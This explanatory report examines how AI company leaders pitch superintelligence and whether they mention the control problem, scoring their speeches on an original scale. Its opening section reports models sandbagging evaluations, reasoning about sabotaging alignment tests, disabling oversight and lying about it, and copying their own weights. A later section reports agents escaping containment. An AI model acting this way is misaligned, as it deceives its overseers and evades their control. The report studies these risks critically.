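# How AI company leaders present superintelligence, what they leave out, and with what effects

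## Superintelligence, loss of control and what counts as an omission

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is artificial intelligence that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the earlier stage at which AI roughly matches people. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) counts Meta in the United States and Alibaba in China among the companies now openly aiming for superintelligence. The heads of such companies argue for it in public, often by describing benefits such as new medicines or cheap energy. Critics object that some of them never mention whether people could control it. Whether this objection is fair depends partly on how real the control problem is and partly on what should count as leaving it out.

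The definition of superintelligence goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Most accounts of how AGI would lead to superintelligence involve AI that does AI research. In 1965 the computer scientist I. J. Good imagined a machine that could design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) explains both ideas for lay readers.

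### How people could lose control

Alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and behaviour and what its developers and users intend. Misalignment is a failure of that match, and it can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. Developers train current AI systems by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by writing out each system's goals, and find out afterwards what the training has produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, describes two common ways misalignment arises. First, the score may be a poor measure of what the developers wanted. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, the system may learn the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an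 agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Greater capability does not obviously solve this problem. A more capable system is also better at finding loopholes in whatever its trainers reward, and early evidence supports this. There is also a theoretical argument that a system will usually do better at whatever it is trying to achieve if it keeps running, has more resources and meets no interference. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines a threat that centres on this idea, called "instrumental convergence". In Bostrom's illustration, a superintelligent system given the task of making paper clips takes resources from everything else and comes to treat people as a threat because they would want to stop it.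 The argument does not require malice or consciousness. The writers at Brookings accept it even though they regard AI models as tools with no purposes of their own, because a badly specified task is enough for the argument to apply.

Developers can test a system before release and fix the problems they find, but the tests are less useful if the system can tell it is being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models now regularly can. Evaluators recorded OpenAI's o3 model producing reasoning text about whether it might be in an alignment test and whether to sabotage its own performance in order to be deployed. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after experimenters told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Developers can penalise such behaviour in training, but the model may then learn to produce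 outputs that monitoring misses, leaving developers knowing less than before.

Misalignment would matter less if people could always step in. Uuk and colleagues point out that alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary, because strong enough safeguards could contain a misaligned system. But safeguards may become less effective as the system becomes more capable. In laboratory studies, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty scientists, states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems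 are lacking and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

The difficulty is greater with superintelligence, which would by definition plan better than its overseers. Amadori and colleagues report that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible soon expect an unaligned one to be uncontrollable. Two of the four work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so there is reason for some caution about "virtually all". They also describe a less dramatic way of losing control, in which people come to depend on the systems so heavily that nobody is willing to switch them off.

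There is a fair amount of evidence for the separate ingredients of loss of control, but very little for the whole sequence. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies covering eight properties that loss of control might require, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They rated the overall case "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. Most of the findings come from artificial settings, and the systems date from mid-2025 or earlier. Realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, the ability to recognise one's own circumstances, "weakly implausible", while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached the opposite conclusion. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because the report's claim is mainly about models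 recognising when they are being tested, whereas Uuk and colleagues require genuine self-knowledge, which existing tests cannot distinguish from memorised text.

Experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI. The published estimates that Amadori and colleagues collect include 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and 0% from Yann LeCun, both winners of the Turing Award. The Brookings commentary took a middle position in July 2025, arguing that the problem is real but other harms are more urgent, because no AI agent was close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. That reason no longer holds, since leading companies now give their agents a growing share of their research.

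### Loss of control and its neighbours

Loss of control here means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Published definitions differ on whether control can be regained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, while the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three grades. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. These grades are useful for reading speeches. A chatbot getting round a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event, as *Signals in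 the Noise* (2026) observes, but an executive who admits that chatbots sometimes misbehave has not addressed superintelligence.

People can also lose control gradually, without any machine seizing it. *Signals in the Noise* describes this loss building up through drift and dependency, as people drop out of the systems that govern collective life. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that what AIs can do matters less than what humans cannot. These concerns are part of the question of coexistence, which is how people would live alongside systems more capable than they are and keep authority over them. That question would arise even if the systems did everything their owners asked.

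Misuse differs from loss of control because it is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, made this distinction in a release from the United Nations (2026), where he warned of catastrophic harm from AI "either on its own or due to malicious users". If a terrorist gets a model to help design a pathogen, the model has done what its user wanted. Job losses and concentration of power don't require loss of control either. An employer replaces staff with AI because the AI works, and the problem with concentrated power is that only some people have control.

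A leader can therefore talk about danger at length without mentioning the control problem. Amadori and colleagues describe two schools of thought that make this easy. Proponents of what they call the dominance doctrine predict that the first state or company to build superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else, and they assume that the builders will keep the system under their command. Proponents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of people's work within an economy that stays recognisable. An executive who warns that a rival country must not build superintelligence first sounds alarmed but still assumes that whoever builds it will control it.

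Similar distinctions appear outside Western safety research. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, sorts risks into five areas. It separates misuse and slow social effects, such as those on employment, from catastrophic and existential risks, a category that begins with loss of control. The categories overlap, however. The catastrophic and existential category also includes the spread of dangerous capabilities, which is largely a misuse concern, and a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human control. The estimate of 10 to 25% that Amadori and colleagues list for Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also includes intentional misuse, so it does not show how much of the danger he attributes to loss of control.

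### How a benefit frame leaves the problem out

Framing a subject means selecting some aspects of it and making them prominent, so that a certain view of it seems natural. Communication researchers still use the account in Entman's *Framing* (1993), in which people can use a frame to do any or all of the following: define a problem, name its causes, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news. Journalists who used it treated certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side.

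One invented example is "Superintelligence could cure diseases that medicine has fought for centuries, and people are dying while we wait." Another is "Superintelligence could cure diseases that medicine has fought for centuries, but nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under human control."

| Job of the frame | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Disease | A system that people may be unable to control |
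| Cause | The limits of medicine, and waiting | An unsolved technical problem |
| Judgement | Delay costs lives | Building it now is a gamble |
| Remedy | Build superintelligence soon | Solve control first |

Nothing in the first sentence is false, and one person could believe both. But the second sentence treats AI as part of the problem, while the first presents it only as the remedy, so the question of whether it will do as people intend never comes up. The speaker has left out the control problem without denying it or playing it down. The judgements and remedies in the table are mostly implied, which is normal. Entman notes that a single sentence may do several of the four jobs and that a frame need not do them all.

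Entman wrote that most frames are "defined by what they omit as well as include". As evidence, he cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the cautious programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as leaving 400 to die. This shows that wording can change choices a lot, but the experiment fits the case of superintelligence imperfectly. People who hear that 200 of 600 will live can work out that 400 will die, but they can't work out the control problem from a sentence about curing disease. Omitting the problem might therefore have a larger effect, or a smaller one if the audience has already heard about it elsewhere. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced anyone.

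### A scale for what leaders mention

A benefit-only pitch is a public case for building superintelligence that names benefits but no problem of control, misalignment or coexistence. Few speeches either omit these problems entirely or cover them fully, so this report grades speeches on the following scale. The scale is original to this report, and the examples are invented.

| Level | What the speaker does | Example |
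|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names no risk | "It will be the greatest instrument science has ever had." |
| 1 | Names only other risks, such as misuse, job losses or concentration of power | "We must keep it out of the hands of terrorists." |
| 2 | Names loss of control, misalignment or coexistence in passing | "Of course it has to stay under control, and I'm confident it will." |
| 3 | Discusses one of these and proposes a response | "We can't yet verify what such a system is aiming at, so outside testers will have the power to stop its release." |

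Levels 0 and 1 both count as benefit-only pitches if the speaker is arguing for superintelligence, which may seem harsh on a speaker who has discussed terrorism at length. A speech that uses the word "safe" or "responsible" stays at 0 unless the speaker gives some idea of what might go wrong. A promise to take the issue seriously does not count as a response, so a speech that offers only that stays at 2. Level 3 does not measure the quality of a plan, because a speaker can reach it with a bad one.

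A score applies only to the text being scored. A reader can score a speech on superintelligence that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, gave in 2025, but the score would not show what Wu believes or what Alibaba's engineers publish. Speeches at product launches also have their own conventions, and *Textual silence and the discourse of homelessness* (Huckin, 2002) lists genre-based silence separately from manipulative silence. Accusing a person or company of silence requires more than one text, preferably from settings where the subject would be hard to avoid.

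Not every omission misleads. *Propaganda by Omission* (2019) treats silence on a topic as a problem when the missing information is relevant and its absence skews the audience's understanding. A talk to alignment researchers can skip the control problem without misleading them, since they already work on it. The same omission can mislead investors or legislators who have never heard of the problem, but only if mentioning it would have taught them something they need to know, and a level 2 aside might not have taught them much.

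## What company leaders in different countries have said about superintelligence

On 24 September 2025, Eddie Wu told Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou how AI would reach superintelligence and what people would gain from it. His speech comes about as close to presenting only benefits as any speech by the head of a large company. The other leaders compared here named more dangers, though these were often dangers other than loss of control. OpenAI's leaders began writing about loss of control at length in autumn 2026.

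### Eddie Wu's three stages

In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, Afra called the keynote by Alibaba's CEO, Wu, the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. Until then, Chinese executives had mostly talked about practical uses. The fullest English text is the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). Wu said that AGI "now appears inevitable" and would free people from 80% of routine work. He said superintelligence would create "super scientists" and engineers who could make breakthroughs in medicine, materials, sustainable energy and interstellar travel.

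Wu described three stages on the way to superintelligence. In the first, "learning from humans", models absorb the text people have put on the internet and learn to converse and reason. In the second, "assisting humans", they use software tools, write code and operate physical devices. Wu said AI was now in this stage, with people still setting the goals and the AI breaking them into tasks and carrying them out. Wu thought agents and robots might one day outnumber people and be connected to most of the world's data, which would create the conditions for the third stage.

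Wu said the third stage, "surpassing humans", requires raw data and self-learning. A carmaker's chief executive, in his example, plans next year's model from surveys and meetings, which provide only second-hand information. An AI with direct access to all the data from the vehicles could design a far better car. Through self-learning, models would build their own training infrastructure, optimise the flow of data and upgrade their own architecture. Wu predicted that every interaction would adjust them slightly and that after countless cycles an early form of superintelligence would emerge, at which point humanity would have pressed the "accelerator".

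The control problem should come up at this third stage. In the experiment with the misplaced coin, researchers designed the training themselves and the agent still learned the wrong goal. In Wu's third stage, the models redesign the training, and Wu no longer mentions the human-defined goals of the second stage. Wu said the models would "correct biases" as they went, but not by whose standard. The car example hides the difficulty, because a carmaker can test a finished car and see whether it sells. It is much less clear how people would check whether a system that plans better than they do still pursues their goals.

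Whether Wu named any risk depends on which transcript one reads. In the shorter English version that accompanies Afra's article, Wu goes from data centres straight to the new ways people and AI will work together. Wu names no risk in that version, so it would score 0. In the Geopolitechs transcript, Wu asks near the end how people will live with an intelligence beyond their own ("how will we coexist?") and immediately answers, "We are optimistic about the future." Wu then talks about programmers who give one instruction in the evening and have a working system by morning, and suggests that each person may one day have the equivalent of 100 graphics processors working for them.

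Geopolitechs presents its text as the full transcript, and it is longer throughout, so someone most likely condensed the other version. *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争* (李, 2025), a Chinese account of the speech, describes the same three stages under the same labels, so the translations seem accurate on the main argument.

The fuller speech scores a weak 2 on a literal reading of the scale, because coexistence counts and Wu mentioned it in passing. A stricter reader could fairly give it 0, since Wu asked how people would live alongside superintelligence but not whether they would keep authority over it, and the answer was about productivity. Still, a critic who had only the shorter version would accuse Wu of ignoring the subject, which is not quite true. I doubt the difference mattered much to the audience, because someone who had never heard of the control problem would not have learned of it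 from a question that Wu answered with optimism.

### Wu's later speeches

*The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025) gives an edited transcript of the speech Wu made six weeks later at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Wu described the same three stages, but now said superintelligence "remains far in the future". Wu tied the speech to a State Council plan for a "smart" economy by 2035, dwelt on what AI could do for elderly people, children and people with disabilities, and presented AI as helping to close the digital divide. Wu ended by hoping for a "secure" and inclusive future, without suggesting what might threaten it. The edited transcript scores 0.

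At the same conference, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said that AI could take over most human work within ten to twenty years and expressed pessimism about the effect on society. This is only a level 1 statement, but it shows that a speaker from a Chinese company could be openly pessimistic in that setting.

Wu made a bigger claim on returning to the Hangzhou conference on 22 September 2026. According to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*, Wu predicted that machines would eventually do 1,000 times as much thinking as people, up from less than 3% of the human total today. Those figures imply growth of more than 33,000 times, with machines doing about 99.9% of all thinking. Wu compared this with the Industrial Revolution, which turned physical power into a commodity, and predicted that top-level thinking would become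 a commodity too. Every specialised field, Wu said, could have millions of AI scientists.

Wu also described real benefits. Research on rare diseases lacks experts because the returns are uncertain, and according to *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026), from the Chinese portal NetEase, Wu argued that large numbers of agents could work on such neglected problems. He also argued that the defining products of the new era did not exist yet. When Thomas Edison opened a power station in 1882, electricity mostly replaced oil lamps and candles, and household appliances came later. On this view, AI that writes code is an early use of the technology, as lighting was for electricity.

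Superintelligence remained Alibaba's goal. 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026), a report from a Shanghai news site, says Wu thought the technical path to it was gradually becoming clear and that Alibaba planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters to move towards it. The self-improvement Wu had forecast a year earlier had also begun. *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), a company release carried by Media OutReach Newswire, describes a month of fully automated runs in which the model Qwen3.8-Max completed 33 cycles of finding its own errors, running experiments and checking data. Together with other training techniques, this raised its score on an independent index from 40 to 45. In another experiment, the model worked on part of a chip for more than 60 hours and cut that part's area by 42%.

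The coverage uses some AI safety terms, but with different meanings. 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, reports Wu as saying that AI must "align" (对齐) with human culture, taste and values. The passage is about models that handle sound, images and facial expressions, and its point is that intelligence is not enough if people find a model awkward to deal with. This overlaps somewhat with alignment in the safety sense, since it includes values, but Wu was describing a product that understands its users. The release also advertises a platform on which businesses can "safely control human-agent collaboration", and Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer listed security, control, trust and identity checks among the things companies need before they use agents widely. Such measures would let a bank decide which agent may open which file, but would not necessarily let it correct a system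 that outthinks its staff.

Wu did talk about how people would live. In 网易's *阿里CEO最新判断：思考不再是人类的特权* (2026), Wu said that a farmer before the Industrial Revolution could not have imagined anyone paying to tire themselves out in a gym, and that the camera freed painters from having to produce likenesses. Wu said machines would take the heavy work and leave people time, creativity and the enjoyment of beautiful things. Wu closed, in Yicai's translation, with "The more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become."

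That closing line assumes an answer to the coexistence question, which Wu had at least asked a year earlier. If machines do 99.9% of the thinking, people can stay in charge only if the machines keep doing what people want, and Wu doesn't address that in the published accounts. Those accounts support a provisional score of 0, because they are press reports and a company release. A reporter would be likely to cut a question that takes a few seconds to ask, and someone seems to have cut one like that from the shorter transcript of the 2025 speech.

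### Sam Altman, from warning to pitch and back

Sam Altman's writing covers almost the whole scale. In February 2015, some months before OpenAI was founded, he wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He gave a more general version of the paper clip argument. In a second post, he asked governments to regulate the development of such intelligence. The two posts together score 3 and hardly mention benefits.

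By 2023 Altman was running a company that was building superintelligence. That year he wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's president and chief scientist. They asked why anyone should build superintelligence "given the risks and difficulties", and their first answer was that it would lead to a much better world. They also wanted strong public oversight, with people around the world deciding democratically on the limits, but admitted that they did not know how to design a mechanism for this. *Governance of superintelligence* scores 3, even though it argues for building superintelligence.

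In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay from September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" and described benefits ranging from personal tutors to fixing the climate and settling space. He conceded that the story would not be entirely positive, but the only specific dangers he named were upheaval in the job market and a shortage of computing power that would leave AI mostly to the rich. Unlike the two earlier texts, the essay does not discuss alignment.

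Altman returned to alignment in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), which is harder to score. He wrote that humanity was close to digital superintelligence and that it was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Most of the essay is reassuring and describes the gains. Towards the end, though, Altman proposed first solving the alignment problem, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He even gave an example of misaligned AI that readers already know, the social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their own longer-term wishes. The essay told readers far more than Wu's question did, but I would still give it 2, because "solve alignment" only restates the problem, and Altman didn't explain how to solve it or what to do if nobody can.

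In April 2026, Altman emphasized a different danger, that of a handful of companies "using and controlling superintelligence" (quoted in TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised widespread flourishing but warned that the outcome was "not guaranteed". TechRadar found the language of *Our principles* much softer than that of the 2025 essay. The danger Altman described is serious, but his warning assumes that the companies can control superintelligence.

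Two months later, OpenAI published *Built for broad benefit*, which fits level 2 almost perfectly. It explains how AI can expand human capability and prosperity, says that the company is "clear-eyed about the risks", and adds one sentence requiring powerful systems to be safe, aligned with human intent and under human control. The next sentence returns to the mission of benefiting all of humanity. Readers who already know about the control problem will recognize it in the requirement, but newcomers would not learn that nobody yet knows how to meet it.

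### Other American leaders

Mark Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) is a short text with one sentence on safety. The head of Meta wrote that the company's systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and promised everyone a superintelligence of their own that would help them reach their goals, create things and be better friends. On safety, he wrote that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta will have to be rigorous about reducing them and careful about what it releases openly. He did not say what the concerns were, which is striking in a text that also reports self-improving systems. That sentence alone would earn the text a score of 0. It scores 1 because Zuckerberg also warned that superintelligence could become a force for replacing large parts of society, which is a worry about work and power.

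Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote about the benefits and the risks in separate essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is the most detailed benefit essay of the group. It predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Amodei opened by explaining that Anthropic usually talks about risks and that this essay would not, and later noted in passing that an unaligned AI would return the discussion to risk. The essay scores 2, although Amodei was unusually honest in announcing the omission. The companion piece, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), clearly scores 3. It deals with AI systems that act against their developers' intentions before it turns to misuse, the seizure of power and job losses. Amodei's proposed responses include training models on written principles, studying their inner workings and passing laws that force companies to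 disclose what they find.

Someone who read only the first essay would misunderstand Amodei's views. Scoring each text separately cannot capture how an author splits his views across several texts.

In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft announced a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence", which he described as capabilities that "work for, in service of, people and humanity" (quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*). A slogan like that would score 0 without further detail. In his essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman also asked how anyone could contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He proposed building systems for particular fields, such as medicine, and limiting their autonomy. The essay scores 3, and it suggests that a company leader can promote superintelligence and discuss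 loss of control in the same text. It is unclear whether the limits would survive competition from companies without them.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has shown less interest in the goal. In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed economic growth as the real test. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, went further in a January 2026 podcast and complained that respected people had done damage with stories about the end of the world. Huang disputed the danger rather than omitting it, and the scale handles that badly because a speaker who denies a risk has still mentioned it. By September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* was listing Huang among the industry figures openly invoking the arrival of AGI.

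### Japan, Europe and other Chinese companies

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has been promising superintelligence for longer than most. In June 2024 he told shareholders that AI 10,000 times smarter than people could arrive within about ten years and that he was born to make it real. In June 2026 he was still using the phrase "blasphemy against AI". By October his tone had changed, and he called the technology "super dangerous" in the wrong hands. That remark is still at level 1 because it is a warning about misuse. A listener could reasonably conclude that superintelligence in the right hands, such as SoftBank's, would be fine.

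In Europe, Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral has not argued for superintelligence. He told *The New York Times* in April 2024 that talk of AGI was about "creating God", and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. He saw the influence of American AI companies on other cultures as a more immediate threat. He does not discuss controlling superintelligence because he does not expect it. The scale applies only to people arguing for superintelligence, so he is not scored.

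Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind from London, expects superintelligence. On the American programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025, he talked about AI helping to end disease, perhaps within a decade, and about "radical abundance". Asked about dangers, he named people misusing AI and the difficulty of keeping control of the systems as they become more powerful. Few leaders have separated these two dangers so clearly for a general audience. Hassabis also worried that competition would tempt companies to cut corners on safety. He wondered how companies and countries might coordinate, but gave no answer in the interview.

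There are fewer statements to draw on from other Chinese company leaders. In two long interviews with a Chinese business outlet in 2023 and 2024, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, described AGI as the company's aim but mostly discussed research, open models and chips. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, played down the prospect of superintelligence in 2025, predicting that AI might surpass people in some respects by 2030 but would still be far behind in most. Wu's speech, which attracted attention because it was unusual, is therefore not representative of Chinese executives in general.

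### Autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models. Axios directly links these events to the alarm among AI leaders that followed. The link is plausible, but the large jumps in capability during the same weeks would have been alarming on their own.

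OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, in which he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". It is unusual for a chief scientist to include their own company among those that have not solved this problem and to link the problem to how fast the company is working.

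*An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the rest of Pachocki's argument. He holds that AI will not remain a tool, and that the main remaining reason to scale it up is to defend against cyberattacks by other scaled-up AIs. Developers can speed up alignment research or slow the growth in capability, and he thinks they should do both. According to the commentary, he is ultimately counting on AI systems to do the alignment research themselves. An obvious worry is that people would have to trust these systems before the research was finished. Pachocki also wanted governments to be involved. Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control* reports a call for common safety standards, so that people "remain in control of the future".

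Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote about "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. He warned that a real loss-of-control event was "entirely possible if we do not act". Later in September, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were also issuing warnings, some of them blunter.

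Altman and Brockman published the fullest statement from company leadership, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes their central promise that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control. They propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold.

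Such a scheme needs a way to measure capability. Altman and Brockman back perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had proposed it a week earlier and published OpenAI's own scores. A single number is easy to compare between companies, but perplexity doesn't measure a system's goals. A limit on it can therefore improve safety only indirectly, by keeping models weak enough for people to oversee. Altman and Brockman seem to accept this, because they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

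They did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to one that did not. The post still scores 3, and they could also point to OpenAI's own conduct, since the company says that it had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A leader's essay cannot show whether the company's lobbying matches it, and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, doubts such essays in general. Bores wrote in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

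OpenAI had already called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" in November 2025 and asked for more alignment research, and Altman had written something at least as stark in 2015. The change in autumn 2026 was that OpenAI's leaders said the problem was unsolved at their own company and accepted that this might be a reason to go slower. This change was far from universal. Wu's speech about 1,000 times as much machine thinking came sixteen days after *An Alien Mind*, and Son's October warning was about the technology falling into the wrong hands.

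### The statements compared

The table lists the main texts by date. It covers a selected sample of prominent people who have discussed superintelligence, so it can't be used to estimate how often leaders leave out loss of control. Scores marked "provisional" are based on an edited text, press accounts or a single remark.

| Speaker | Country | Date | Occasion | Audience | Benefits named | Control problem named | Score |
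|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | US | Feb–Mar 2015 | Two blog posts | General readers | Hardly any | A system indifferent to people takes what they need | 3 |
| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever | US | 2023 | Company post | Public, governments | A much better world | Governing superintelligence and making it safe | 3 |
| Altman | US | Sept 2024 | *The Intelligence Age* | General readers | Tutors, climate, space | None | 1 |
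| Amodei | US | Oct 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | General readers | Decades of biology in years | Unaligned AI, in an aside | 2 |
| Hassabis | UK | Apr 2025 | Television interview | General public | End of disease, abundance | Keeping control of stronger systems | 2 |
| Altman | US | June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | General readers | Science, productivity | Alignment, to be solved first | 2 |
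| Zuckerberg | US | July 2025 | *Personal Superintelligence* | General readers | Personal goals, creativity | None; unspecified "safety concerns" | 1 |
| Wu | China | Sept 2025 | Alibaba Cloud conference | Developers, customers | Medicine, energy, climate | Coexistence, as a question | 2 |
| Wu | China | Nov 2025 | World Internet Conference | Industry | Productivity, inclusion | None | 0 (provisional) |
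| Suleyman | US | Nov 2025 | Launch of a research team | General readers | Medicine, service to people | Containing and aligning a system smarter than people | 3 |
| Amodei | US | Jan 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | General readers | Few; the subject is risk | AI acting against its developers' intentions | 3 |
| OpenAI | US | June 2026 | Company statement | Public | Capability, prosperity | Alignment and control, in one sentence | 2 |
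| Pachocki | US | Sept 2026 | *An Alien Mind* | General readers | Cyber defence | Unsolved alignment and monitoring | 3 |
| Wu | China | Sept 2026 | Alibaba Cloud conference | Developers, customers | Rare diseases, leisure | None in published accounts | 0 (provisional) |
| Son | Japan | Oct 2026 | Public remarks | General public | Not scored | None; "wrong hands" | 1 (provisional) |
| Altman and Brockman | US | Nov 2026 | Company post | Public, rival companies | Not scored | Losing control of the future | 3 |

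Leaders in both the United States and China have made pitches for superintelligence that mention only its benefits. Altman's 2024 essay and Zuckerberg's manifesto are the most certain cases because their full texts are public. Wu's two later speeches probably belong with them. But Altman also wrote several of the texts that score 3, and Amodei's two essays differ by a point because one is about benefits and the other about risks. For at least Altman and Amodei, the score depends heavily on the text's purpose.

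The texts at level 2 vary most. Altman told readers in 2025 that alignment had to come before everything else, and Hassabis distinguished losing control from misuse. OpenAI's June statement and Wu's keynote contained only a sentence or two on the subject before the discussion of benefits. A count of leaders who mention the problem would miss these differences, since all four would be included.

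## Systematic studies of executives' language

The scores in the table above depend on one reader's choice of texts and judgement of them. Discourse analysis, the systematic study of what texts assert, assume and leave out, can reduce both problems if the analyst follows set rules for choosing texts and labelling sentences. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) applied such rules to writing by American AI executives and investors. In 13 of 14 texts, the writer admitted some concern about AI and then argued that it was acceptable, proposed a technical fix or dismissed it. This suggests that complete silence about risk is rare, at least in long essays. The study counts every kind of concern together, so it doesn't show how often these writers mention losing control of AI.

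### How the coding works

Pérez-Urbina looked for something broader than omission, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems, which the study calls the "techno-supremacy doctrine". People who hold it see social problems as technical ones, look for a single fix, rank technology above other approaches and have an almost religious faith in what it can do.

The study began with 19 people who, in March 2025, had power over the funding and building of AI. They included the heads of the leading AI companies and of Nvidia, partners in venture capital firms that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic, and Elon Musk. Pérez-Urbina searched for articles, blog posts and book chapters of at least 750 words in which these people discussed the effects of technology on society, and found 32 published since 2017. The study took two texts from each of the seven people who had written enough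 to qualify: Altman, Amodei, Suleyman, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences. "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind", an invented example, gets one label for promising a utopian future and another for treating technology as the driver of progress. Twelve labels mark expressions of the doctrine, and each has an opposite for sentences that contradict it. Ten more labels mark responses to concerns about AI. Every label counts for or against the doctrine with a weight of 1 or 2. These are the weights for responses to concerns:

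| Response to a concern | Side | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a risk | Anti | 1 |
| Proposing a remedy that is not mainly technical, such as a law | Anti | 2 |
| Proposing a technical remedy | Pro | 2 |
| Dismissing the concern or calling it minor | Pro | 2 |
| Justifying, refuting, deflecting or reframing the concern | Pro | 1 |
| Reporting a concern that other people have raised | Pro | 1 |

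Two scores summarise each text:

- Adherence = pro − anti
- Balance = the smaller of the two ÷ (pro + anti)

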